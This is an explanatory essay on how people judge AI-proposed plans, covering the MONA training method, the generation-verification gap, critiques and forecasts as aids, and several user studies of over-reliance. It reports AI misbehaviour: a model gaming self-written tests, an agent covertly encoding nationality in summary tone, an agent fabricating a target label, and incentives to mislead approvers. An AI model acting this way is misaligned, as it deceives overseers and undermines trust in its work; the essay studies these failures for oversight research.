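# AI critiques and outcome forecasts as aids to human plan evaluation

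## What it takes to judge a plan, and how AI aids are meant to help

In AI-assisted plan evaluation, a person uses AI output to help decide whether to adopt a plan that an AI system has proposed. A plan is a sequence of actions that someone judges before anyone carries it out, such as a schedule for moving an office or a series of changes to a company's software. The AI system that proposes the plan is the planner, and the person who accepts it, rejects it or chooses between several plans is the judge. An aid is anything an AI produces to help the judge, such as a list of objections or a forecast.

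The judge's ability to evaluate plans limits how much an organisation can gain from a planner. If the planner produces an excellent plan and a disastrous one, the organisation gets the excellent one only if the judge can tell them apart. A better planner does not remove this difficulty and may well increase it, since its bad plans are likely to read better too.

Training can also pass the judge's mistakes on to the planner. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. If raters like something false or flattering, training pushes the model towards that too. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a case of human ratings rewarding the wrong thing.

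### A design that rests on the judge

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the training method that this team at Google DeepMind proposes, and it puts a great deal of weight on a judge's foresight. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Ordinarily an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. A step that pays off ten moves later becomes more frequent even if no person understands why it paid, and even if it paid because the agent had interfered with the scoring. Under MONA an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who looks at the step and estimates how useful it will be for the rest of the task. In situation *s*, the two methods favour different actions *a*:

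Ordinary training: maximise *r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: maximise *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the overseer's approval. Later results do not appear in the second line at all.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, earning reward when the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, but it scored poorly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and did better on the held-out tests. The setting was small, with two steps per task, and the team had to instruct the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

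In a second experiment, which bears more directly on plans, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary. When the team replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. So approval has to depend on whether the step looks good to the overseer beforehand, not on how things turn out.

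MONA therefore depends entirely on the overseer's judgment, and it offers no protection against a single step that merely looks good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A complete plan submitted as text for approval is a single, very large step, so it carries this risk. Poor approval can also produce an agent that doesn't cheat but rarely does the intended task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced exact approval with a learned approximation in a toy grid world. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath's training runs were very short, which probably explains much of the shortfall.

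Farquhar and colleagues rank, by safety, ways for an overseer to estimate the value of an agent's step. In the safest, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve only steps that would help them do it, which more or less limits the agent to plans the overseer could have devised. The team expects overseers to be right more often under a looser rule, where they predict the step's value assuming the agent will carry on, because "it is easier to evaluate plans than to generate and execute them". Further down the ranking, the overseer uses aids, such as handing the prediction to a prediction market or a research team, or watching a simulation. These aids create problems of their own. For example, traders in a market may correctly foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating.

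### The generation-verification gap

The claim about evaluating plans concerns the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good plan and recognising one. The gap is enormous for some kinds of work. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Anyone with a reliable test for good answers could find one by trying candidates until one passed, so the gap comes from the effort of searching, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains. A judge of plans has only an approximate test. Selecting plans with it raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is good.

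In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several gaps that the literature on language models often treats as one: recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, checking a solution is easier than finding it, and people can recognise great prose that they could never write. Judging a plan doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes, because it takes facts about a particular place, some checking of whether the steps fit together, and a prediction of how the plan will turn out.

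Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. His most interesting evidence is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree and still be wrong.

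For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of computer programs that eventually stop. Anybody can write one, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Commenters replied that a judge need not cope with every program and can send back anything whose soundness is not obvious. That seems right, and judges of plans should do it more often, though they will also lose good plans that are hard to follow. MONA has the same drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues knowingly accept. Their example is "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

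### Why the gap can be narrow for plans

Suppose someone has to judge a clinic's plan to move its patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. The planner proposes to close the old system at six on Friday, export the records overnight, import them on Saturday, spend Sunday checking a sample and training the front-desk staff, and open on the new system at eight on Monday.

In classical AI planning, whether a plan is valid has an exact answer. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. For example, a robot can pick up a ball only if it is in the same room and has a free gripper, so a checker steps through the plan and confirms that both conditions hold before each pickup. This works because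 someone has already written down every precondition and effect. Validity is always relative to that description of the world, and no such description exists for the clinic.

So a plan may have a flaw that does not show in its text. "Import the records on Saturday" is a sensible instruction, but if the import tool cannot read the old system's files, a judge will not discover the problem by rereading the plan. In mathematics, by contrast, an error in a proof is on the page. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three language models, checking their own solutions to hard problems step by step, judged steps correctly at a higher rate than they had produced correct ones. That is encouraging for mathematics, but the result concerns models and finished solutions, and it does not transfer to a person reading a proposal.

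The worst flaw may also be an omission. The clinic's plan has no way to return to the old system if the import goes wrong. Each step in the plan could be fine, and a judge who carefully checks them one by one will approve it. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that it is usually easy to confirm a specific problem once somebody has named it, but much harder to confirm that no problems remain.

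The judge also has to choose before the outcome is known. A person evaluating finished code can run it. Leike left open whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it, and suggested that with possibly malicious code, rewriting all of it could be easier. People judging plans are always in that position. A trial run helps where one is possible, but the clinic will open with the new system for the first time only once, on a Monday morning.

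The goal is usually vague too. *The Verification Horizon*, which is about AI agents that write software, treats verification as the harder problem now, partly because people never fully specify what they want. The clinic, for example, asked for a weekend move without stating that no patient should receive the wrong dose on Monday, though it presumably wanted that too.

Generating a plan may be easier than the slogan suggests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) is about grading test answers, but its formal argument also applies to plans. An acceptable answer is easier to produce when a larger share of the possible answers are acceptable, but a checker still has to separate the barely acceptable from the barely unacceptable. A clinic can move its records in dozens of acceptable ways, so producing an acceptable plan may not be especially hard.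 Most of the difficulty may lie in telling it from a similar one that fails.

### Four aids applied to one plan

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a specific part of the work. For the clinic it might read: "The plan closes the old system on Friday and has no step for reopening it. If Saturday's import fails, the clinic has no working records on Monday." The judge can confirm this by looking at the plan, without trusting the model that wrote the critique. Leike makes the same argument about code in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: checking whether a suspected bug is real takes much less work than finding it. Critiques are the natural remedy for missing steps, but a critique that raises three objections gives no assurance that the plan doesn't have a fourth problem.

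Claim decomposition splits the plan into separate statements that someone can check, such as "the import tool reads the old system's file format" and "the overnight export finishes before Saturday morning". This moves the judge's attention from the text to the world, where such flaws lie. The clinic can, for example, try the import tool on ten records on Wednesday. But the list covers only what the plan assumes. The planner never claimed that the clinic could return to the old system, so the list would not include that. When a model draws up the list, its selection of claims also determines, in effect, what the judge will look into.

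An outcome simulation is a model-generated account of what would happen if the clinic followed the plan. For example, it might read, "At 8:10 on Monday, nine patients are waiting. Appointments appear on the screen, but the allergy field is blank for anyone who registered before 2015, and the receptionist is phoning the software company." Such an account can bring to mind a problem that no one would have listed. However, a vivid account may describe an unlikely outcome, and the judge generally cannot inspect the world model behind it, which is whatever the system uses to predict the consequences of actions. Some researchers also use simulated outcomes in training, where they show one to raters before they rate and call this hindsight feedback.

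An outcome forecast gives the probability that a stated result will occur, such as a 70% chance of full service by noon on Monday. It is the easiest aid to use, particularly for comparing plans. If moving one department at a time gets 90%, the judge can weigh that against the 70%. It is also the hardest aid to check. Monday's outcome can't show whether 70% was the right number. The judge would need a long record of forecasts to see whether roughly seven in ten of those at 70% came true. The judge also can't tell from the number what might go wrong.

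These aids therefore differ in how much of the judging they leave to the person. A judge can verify that the plan has no way back without trusting the AI, and can test the import tool, but has to take the forecast more or less on trust. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, instead contrasts tools that "recommend and defend" a conclusion with tools that provide input to a person's own reasoning. He puts simulation in the second group because it recommends nothing. That is a fair description of the format, but a simulation in which Monday goes smoothly already includes the model's assessment of the plan and comes close to recommending it.

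### Measuring whether an aid helps

Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that the judge gets right, can be a very misleading measure of an aid, though it is the obvious one. Suppose a planner presents 100 plans as sound, but 20 of them are not (all numbers here are invented). One judge evaluates the plans alone, and a comparable judge evaluates them with an aid that supplies a fluent explanation of why each plan should work.

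| | Judge alone | Judge with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right (accepts a sound plan) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Catch rate (rejects a flawed plan) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Overall accuracy | 68 of 100 (68%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The catch rate is how often the judge is right when the AI is wrong. Here it has halved, even though overall accuracy has risen by 14 points and passed the 80% that the clinic would get by accepting every plan. The aided judge rejects 20 fewer sound plans but accepts six more flawed ones. If accepting a flawed plan does more than about 3.3 times the damage of rejecting a sound one (20 divided by 6), the aid has made things worse, and for a clinic's patient records the ratio is plausibly far higher.

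The arithmetic behind the table also explains why the problem gets harder to see as AI improves. With *p* for the share of cases in which the AI is right,

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (catch rate).

At *p* = 0.8, the catch rate makes up one fifth of the weight in overall accuracy. At *p* = 0.99, it could fall from 60% to zero and overall accuracy would drop by only 0.6 of a point, which few experiments could detect. The catch rate is not enough by itself either, since a judge who rejects every plan scores 100% on it. It is also noisy, because it is calculated only from the few cases in which the AI is wrong. With 20 flawed plans, one more catch raises it by five points.

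The gap between the two rates matters in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that showing people an AI's two most likely answers helped them mainly when the AI was right.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the judge could have known better. To test the second condition, an experiment needs a group of judges who work without the aid. In the table, the aided judge accepts 14 flawed plans. A judge working alone rejects at least six of those, so a person could evidently have known better. The other eight may include plans whose flaws no one could have found with the information the judge had, and accepting one of those is a mistake but not over-reliance.

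## How people judge AI-written plans, and what prompts change

Researchers studied how professionals judge machine-made plans well before language models could write them. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had airline pilots replan flights with a computer's help. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) extended the work to airline dispatchers in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. Some versions of the tool calculated the consequences of routes that people sketched, while another version also suggested a route. The suggestion affected which plans the professionals chose, and it could lead them to a poor one. This seems to be partly because people who see a suggestion early consider the rest of the problem with it in mind.

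People who judge a language model's plan usually read it before they have worked out one of their own.

### Six everyday plans, three of them flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. The actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

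The four groups differed in how much control people had. The assistant planned and acted alone for 63 participants. Another 64 could intervene only in the execution, 61 could edit only the plan, and 60 could do both. Those who could edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who could intervene in the execution saw each action before the assistant carried it out, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. People in every group also said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

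Three of the six plans had a known flaw. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step, but the assistant performs only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

| Task | The plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, assistant alone | Correct result, user in both stages |
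|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Last step matches no available action | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

The trust column pools the 127 people who could not edit the plan, using the rates He and colleagues report for each group. These people expressed trust 87% of the time for both the three sound plans and the three flawed ones, which gives a catch rate of about 13%. Their answers were therefore practically no help in telling sound plans from flawed ones. Across all participants, judgements of the plan were right 50% of the time, which is what a person would score by trusting all six.

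This scoring probably makes people look somewhat worse at judging plans than they were. The researchers asked about the outcome but marked the answers against their own rating of the plan, and the two did not always agree. The credit card plan lacked a necessary step, according to the paper's appendix, yet the assistant working alone still got the correct result 78% of the time, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is a clearer example of misplaced trust, because it never worked unless somebody changed it, yet 84% trusted it.

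The trip to Japan went wrong in the opposite way, because the plan was sound but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without user involvement, it failed in 94% of runs. A person could have judged the plan correctly and still mispredicted the outcome. Even among plans with the top quality rating, only two thirds led to a correct result.

### What editing and supervision changed

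The plans got slightly worse on average when people could edit them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The currency plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.3 or 2.4 on a five-point quality scale, but all three sound plans got worse. The alarm plan fell from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 among people who edited it and then left the execution to the assistant. In that group the alarms came out right 75% of the time, compared with 95% when the assistant did everything. People who are invited to edit a plan presumably assume that something needs editing, and if they can't tell a sound plan from a flawed one, they will sometimes try to fix a sound one.

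Participants' choice of edits is consistent with this. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. The currency plan needed one of its steps split, but few people noticed.

Supervising the execution was more useful, though the gain was statistically significant only for the Japan trip. There, with an unedited plan, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% when people could intervene. The mistake was much easier to see during execution because participants could compare a particular itinerary with the request, whereas the plan included only a step to choose a suitable one.

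Over all six tasks, people who took part in both stages got correct results 56% of the time, against 54% for the assistant alone, a difference too small to mean much. He and colleagues also give a more favourable comparison, 58% against 54%, which leaves out the cases in which a participant's edits had lowered the plan's quality. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to study supervision by itself, but it makes the comparison of little use for judging whether human involvement is worthwhile overall, since harm from editing is one of the effects of involvement. Participants who were more involved also reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

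### Why the flawed plans passed

He and colleagues suggest that the plans convinced people because they looked well made. Each had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Participants' comments fit this explanation. One wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement, and another mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, which would have required showing some people the same flaws in a less polished-looking plan.

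The kind of flaw probably matters at least as much. Read as ordinary English, the steps in the currency plan (log in, buy the euros, sell the dollars) do what the user wants. The plan is flawed only because of how this assistant turns steps into actions. Participants had learned that rule in a tutorial and could open a list of the available actions, but while editing they couldn't see which action a step would become. They had to remember the rule to judge the plan by it, and most evidently judged the text instead. The Saturday import in the clinic's plan has the same problem.

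In line with this explanation, He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action next to each step while the person edits. They also suggest letting the assistant run the whole task in simulation first, so that the person can look at the result and decide whether to step in. One participant wanted a similar cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. In the experiment, participants could not return to the plan once execution had started, even after discovering that it was missing an action.

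People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the execution had gone right, as were people who were generally inclined to trust automation. People who saw more risk in a task trusted the plan less, but perceived risk was only weakly related to the plan's actual quality, so much of their distrust was unwarranted.

### An explanation that includes the verdict

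People ought to judge plans better when they have the complete rules and all the information they need. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this kind of task with 30 participants. The plans were instructions for a robot with two grippers to carry balls between rooms, so a patient reader could check them by following the moves.

Each participant judged eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was a classical search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and each had one correct plan and one incorrect plan. With the plain GPT-4o planner, people made the right decision 76% of the time (an average of 1.52 out of 2). They did well above guessing and much better than the people who had to decide whether to trust a currency plan.

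When an explanation accompanied the plan, accuracy rose to 88%, a statistically significant improvement. However, the researchers had prepared these explanations themselves, and each was accurate and included whether the plan was correct. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball to its room. Participants decided after reading the explanation, whereas with the plain planner they decided before learning whether the plan was right.

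So the result mostly measures whether people accept a correct answer when given one, though 12% of decisions were still wrong. A real planner's explanations can be wrong, but no explanation in the experiment defended a flawed plan, so it couldn't show whether a fluent explanation would lead people to approve one.

With the fourth planner, participants could ask for a revision. They chose one of two lines in the plan, and the same model rewrote everything from that line onwards, with no guarantee that the new version was better. People judged the revised plan correctly 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the plain planner. Their trust, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.12 before the revision to 4.45 after it. With the plain planner, trust fell from 3.97 to 3.85 once they learned whether the plan was correct.

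Chen and colleagues suggest that people may check a revised plan less carefully because they assume the planner has corrected it. That would be worrying if true, but neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in trust was statistically significant, and with 30 participants either could easily be chance. The explanation is worth testing properly, since most chat assistants now routinely offer to revise plans.

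Correctness had a much larger effect on trust than either feature. Trust in the classical planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after people learned that its plans had been right. It is somewhat encouraging that people respond to a planner's record when they can see it. But here the experimenters announced the answer after every plan, which nobody will do for the clinic.

### Prompts that interrupt the reader

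Another approach tries to change how people read the plan rather than the plan itself. A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Earlier experiments applied it to single AI recommendations and found that it could reduce over-reliance but that people often disliked it.

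Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI-written plans in an online experiment with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Participants went through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, everyone saw the same plan of four to six steps and the same draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained one planted error each: a wrong step in the plan for the product reviews, a missing step in the plan for the minutes, and irrelevant steps in the plan for summarising a news article.

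After reading both, participants rated how ready the work was to use. They then met one of four conditions:

- **No prompt (60 people).** They clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions (45 people).** They picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in writing it, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. One step was enough, but most people did more.
- **What-if (50 people).** They picked the step they considered most critical and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
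- **Both (59 people).** They did the assumptions exercise and then the what-if exercise.

In the assumptions exercise, someone at the clinic might write that the Saturday import depends on the new system being able to read the old files. In the what-if exercise, they might ask what the clinic would do on Monday if the import failed. Either could be valuable, and it isn't obvious which would expose more errors.

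Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback to the AI, which the researchers used to measure over-reliance. On the three tasks with a planted error, participants who accepted the plan or draft counted as over-reliant. On the two tasks without one, those who rejected the work counted as under-reliant.

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the what-if group had the highest, a small but statistically significant difference. The assumptions group also gave more accurate feedback overall than the what-if group. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt. The paper's abstract describes the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, which matches the ranking but could easily be misread as evidence that the prompt worked better than no prompt.

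In a second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and between tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without a prompt (odds ratio 0.45). Taken literally, this means the prompt did harm, but there is some reason to suspect a labelling error. The adjusted analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, yet Ghosh and colleagues call the two consistent. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had actually predicted *inaccurate* feedback. In that case, the prompt would have cut the odds of a mistake by more than half. Until this is resolved, the safest conclusion is that asking about assumptions worked better than asking what-if questions, but its advantage over no prompt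 is unproven.

The two exercises also differed in how much information they gave about the plan. GPT-4o wrote a list of possible assumptions for each step, including one deliberately wrong option, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template and contained nothing specific to the plan. The assumptions group may therefore have done better because the lists gave them information, in effect a small claim decomposition, rather than because thinking about assumptions is a better habit. That would still be useful to know, but it would mean the judge was relying on a model's idea of what the plan assumed.

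### Effort, helpfulness and what people actually read

Asking people about assumptions did not seem to tire them. Overall cognitive load was about the same in all four groups, and participants rated the assumptions exercise as the least mentally demanding of the three, and significantly less demanding than doing both. This matters because people who review plans all day will find ways to avoid a tiresome prompt.

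People's ratings were a poor guide to which prompt worked. They rated the combination of both exercises significantly more helpful than either alone, but it did not produce significantly better judgements. Doing more thinking may simply feel more helpful. An organisation that chose its review procedure by asking staff what helped would probably have picked the combination, which was the longest option. The abstract also reports that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

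People given the assumptions prompt were also significantly more likely to revise their readiness rating than people given no prompt, although the difference disappeared after adjustment for individual differences. The measure counted changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the revised ratings were more accurate.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people while they tried the exercises. Only four started by reading the plan. Five went to the draft first, and three consulted the plan only now and then. Both exercises led people to return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When the exercise asked for an assumption, this person went back to a step and realised that the AI was relying on information the task had never supplied. Others found the exercise redundant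 because they already understood the AI's reasoning, and one said the what-if questions broke their train of thought.

These findings are hard to apply to plans in general because participants judged each plan together with the draft summary that came from it, and every error in the plan carried over into the draft. They could notice that the summary was bad and then look for the cause. Someone who has to approve a plan before anyone acts has no draft to read, so these results may overstate how many errors people would catch. The prompts might also help more in that situation, since people couldn't skip the plan and go straight to the result.

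### Editing a plan without help

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) had people judge a plan before seeing any of its results. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. The plan was for an analysis of which employees use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether its use goes with more or less time spent on meetings and email. The researchers had planted five flaws in the plan, and participants had to improve it without using AI.

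| Planted flaw | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Removes people who never used Copilot, who are the comparison group | 12 |
| Compares departments only and ignores seniority | 10 |
| Measures adoption by active days alone | 9 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 |
| Presents the correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 |

Altogether, the 20 people caught 39 of a possible 100 flaws. The most damaging flaw was probably the removal of non-users, since nobody can calculate an adoption rate from data that include only adopters, and eight people did not catch it. The group had more reason to look for faults than most judges do, because they were asked whether the plan was good and told to improve it.

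The flaws about seniority and active days are omissions, which tend to be the hardest kind to notice. About half the participants caught each one, helped by instructions that listed the relevant columns in the data, including seniority and two further measures of Copilot use. Participants could compare the plan with the list and see what was missing. A similar list might work for the clinic. If someone other than the planner listed what any move to a new system needs, it would be much easier to notice that the plan includes no way to return to the old one.

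Participants then reviewed a finished notebook, a document combining code with results and commentary, that contained the same five flaws. This time the 20 participants caught only 28 of a possible 100. The number who objected to the removal of non-users fell from 12 to 5. Some may not have bothered to repeat a point they had just made, which could explain part of the drop. It is also plausible that reasoning errors are easier to see in a short plan than among pages of code and charts. If so, reviewing the plan is useful even for an organisation that will inspect the finished work. The notebook also had errors that the plan could not have had. Its correlations were almost exactly zero, but the commentary omitted this and none of the participants noticed.

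People noticed different problems depending partly on their profession. Designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and paid attention to the visuals, product managers asked who the results were for, and data scientists and engineers looked first at the method. Ma and colleagues see these differences as a way for software to infer a user's expertise. The differences also modestly support having more than one person evaluate a plan, preferably people from different backgrounds.

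### Expertise and trust

The same 20 people had earlier spent half an hour working with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, as the instructions stated. The agent tended to invent that record from the same columns it then used to make predictions, so the model appeared very accurate but its predictions were meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it. Four of those 11 were experts in data analysis by the study's measure.

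Expertise helped people understand the work they produced, but only if they applied that expertise. On questions about the work they had just produced, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Three of the eight experts scored zero, though, and those who understood little had handed nearly everything to the agent. People who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in what they produced, but their work was no better.

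Some participants tried to have the agent check the work. One asked it whether the notebook met all the requirements, and another had agents criticise each other's work. Both ended up with complete notebooks, but neither found the flaw. Two cases can't settle whether AI critiques are useful, especially since these were quick requests by people who knew little about the subject. But they show how easily people can mistake a check that the work is complete for a check that it is right.

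One expert described an effect much like the one in the flight-planning experiments. He said that if he started with the AI, he kept relying on it and became more absorbed in its output than in his own original idea. He understood his work better than anyone else in the study but finished very little of it. Across the whole group, people who understood their work better tended to complete less of it. Time pressure probably explains much of this pattern, as the task came from a hiring exercise that normally allowed several days.

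### Stakes, time and the number of flaws

The recent experiments all gave people little reason to worry about a bad plan. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and nobody lost money when the currency exchange failed. People who are responsible for the consequences may check plans more carefully. This is uncertain, though, because the three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and participants trusted those plans just as often as the others.

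The sessions were also short, at most about two hours. Someone who works with the same planner for months may learn where it tends to go wrong, but may also stop reading its plans, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The tasks were limited to errands, puzzles, writing and one data analysis. They didn't include the plans that matter most, such as agent plans that could do serious damage or research plans that take an expert to assess.

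The share of flawed plans was also unusually high. Half the plans in the everyday tasks had flaws, as did half of GPT-4o's plans in the robot puzzles and three of the five plans for writing tasks. People would soon stop using a planner that failed so often. With a better planner, the judge might approve forty sound plans before seeing a flawed one, and would probably be reading less carefully by then.

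## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

A critique points out a flaw that a prompt to think about assumptions would leave the reader to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large test of critiques written by a language model. The OpenAI team used GPT-3-style models, which predate ChatGPT and are long superseded. Unlike later critics, such as the one in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), these models were not trained with RLHF. The experiment is still worth studying, partly because the team also measured whether a model points out the flaws it can detect.

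### Training a model to criticise

The task was topic-based summarisation, in which the writer reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. One question was "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?", and another was about the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. The passage contains everything needed to judge a summary, whereas judging a plan usually requires information from outside its text.

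Contractors hired by OpenAI supplied the training data in three rounds. First they wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to imitate the summaries. Then they rated the model's summaries and wrote critiques of them, each of which had to be specific and address only one problem. In the third round they read the model's critiques and marked the helpful ones. OpenAI trained the final model on the data from all three rounds, including about 15,000 human critiques.

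So a single model could write a summary, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, critique it, and estimate whether a person would find that critique helpful. Saunders and colleagues point out that because the model learned by imitation, it was unlikely to produce a critique that none of the contractors would have written. It could remind raters of objections they already knew how to make, but probably not much more. It also wrote a critique whenever asked, even if the summary was perfect.

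### What the raters saw

The raters came from the same pool of contractors. Each received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question and a summary, and had to write as many different critiques as possible. They had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They also marked how serious each flaw was and rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

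Assisted raters also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and the estimate appeared beside each critique. Raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

Every question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six raters each rated one summary, so one assisted and one unassisted rater saw each version. The misleading summaries provide the best evidence because their writers knew what was wrong with them.

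In the Azerbaijan example, the honest summary said that the interior ministry prevents offences by the police service and ministry staff. The misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted rater raised two objections about missing duties but didn't notice the error about judges. The assisted rater adopted a critique pointing out that the ministry isn't responsible for offences by judges.

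### How many more flaws they found

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that raters found about 50% more flaws in model-written summaries when they had critiques. They also found more flaws in both kinds of human-written summary.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
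| Misleading summaries in which the rater found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' critiques of misleading summaries that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques did not noticeably slow the raters down, apart from the extra minute or so it took to write up each additional flaw. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but raters also found more major and critical ones. The largest group of additional flaws concerned information the summary had left out.

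The results for planted flaws are the closest to a catch rate. Raters caught the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement is large, but assisted raters still missed the flaw more than half the time, even though they could check the text and the task takes about ten minutes at most.

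The share of valid critiques barely changed, which is reassuring because it should have dropped if raters had simply been clicking on whatever the model suggested. But the total number of critiques grew, and the figures in the table imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. This check also covered only the misleading summaries, all of which had a real flaw. The experiment has no equivalent check for sound summaries, where a false objection would do the most damage.

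Most of the flaws that assisted raters listed came straight from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters found flaws, which suggests that they wrote roughly half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. Some of this drop is natural, because the model had already named flaws they would have found anyway. Still, they were now mostly approving the model's suggestions instead of searching for flaws themselves.

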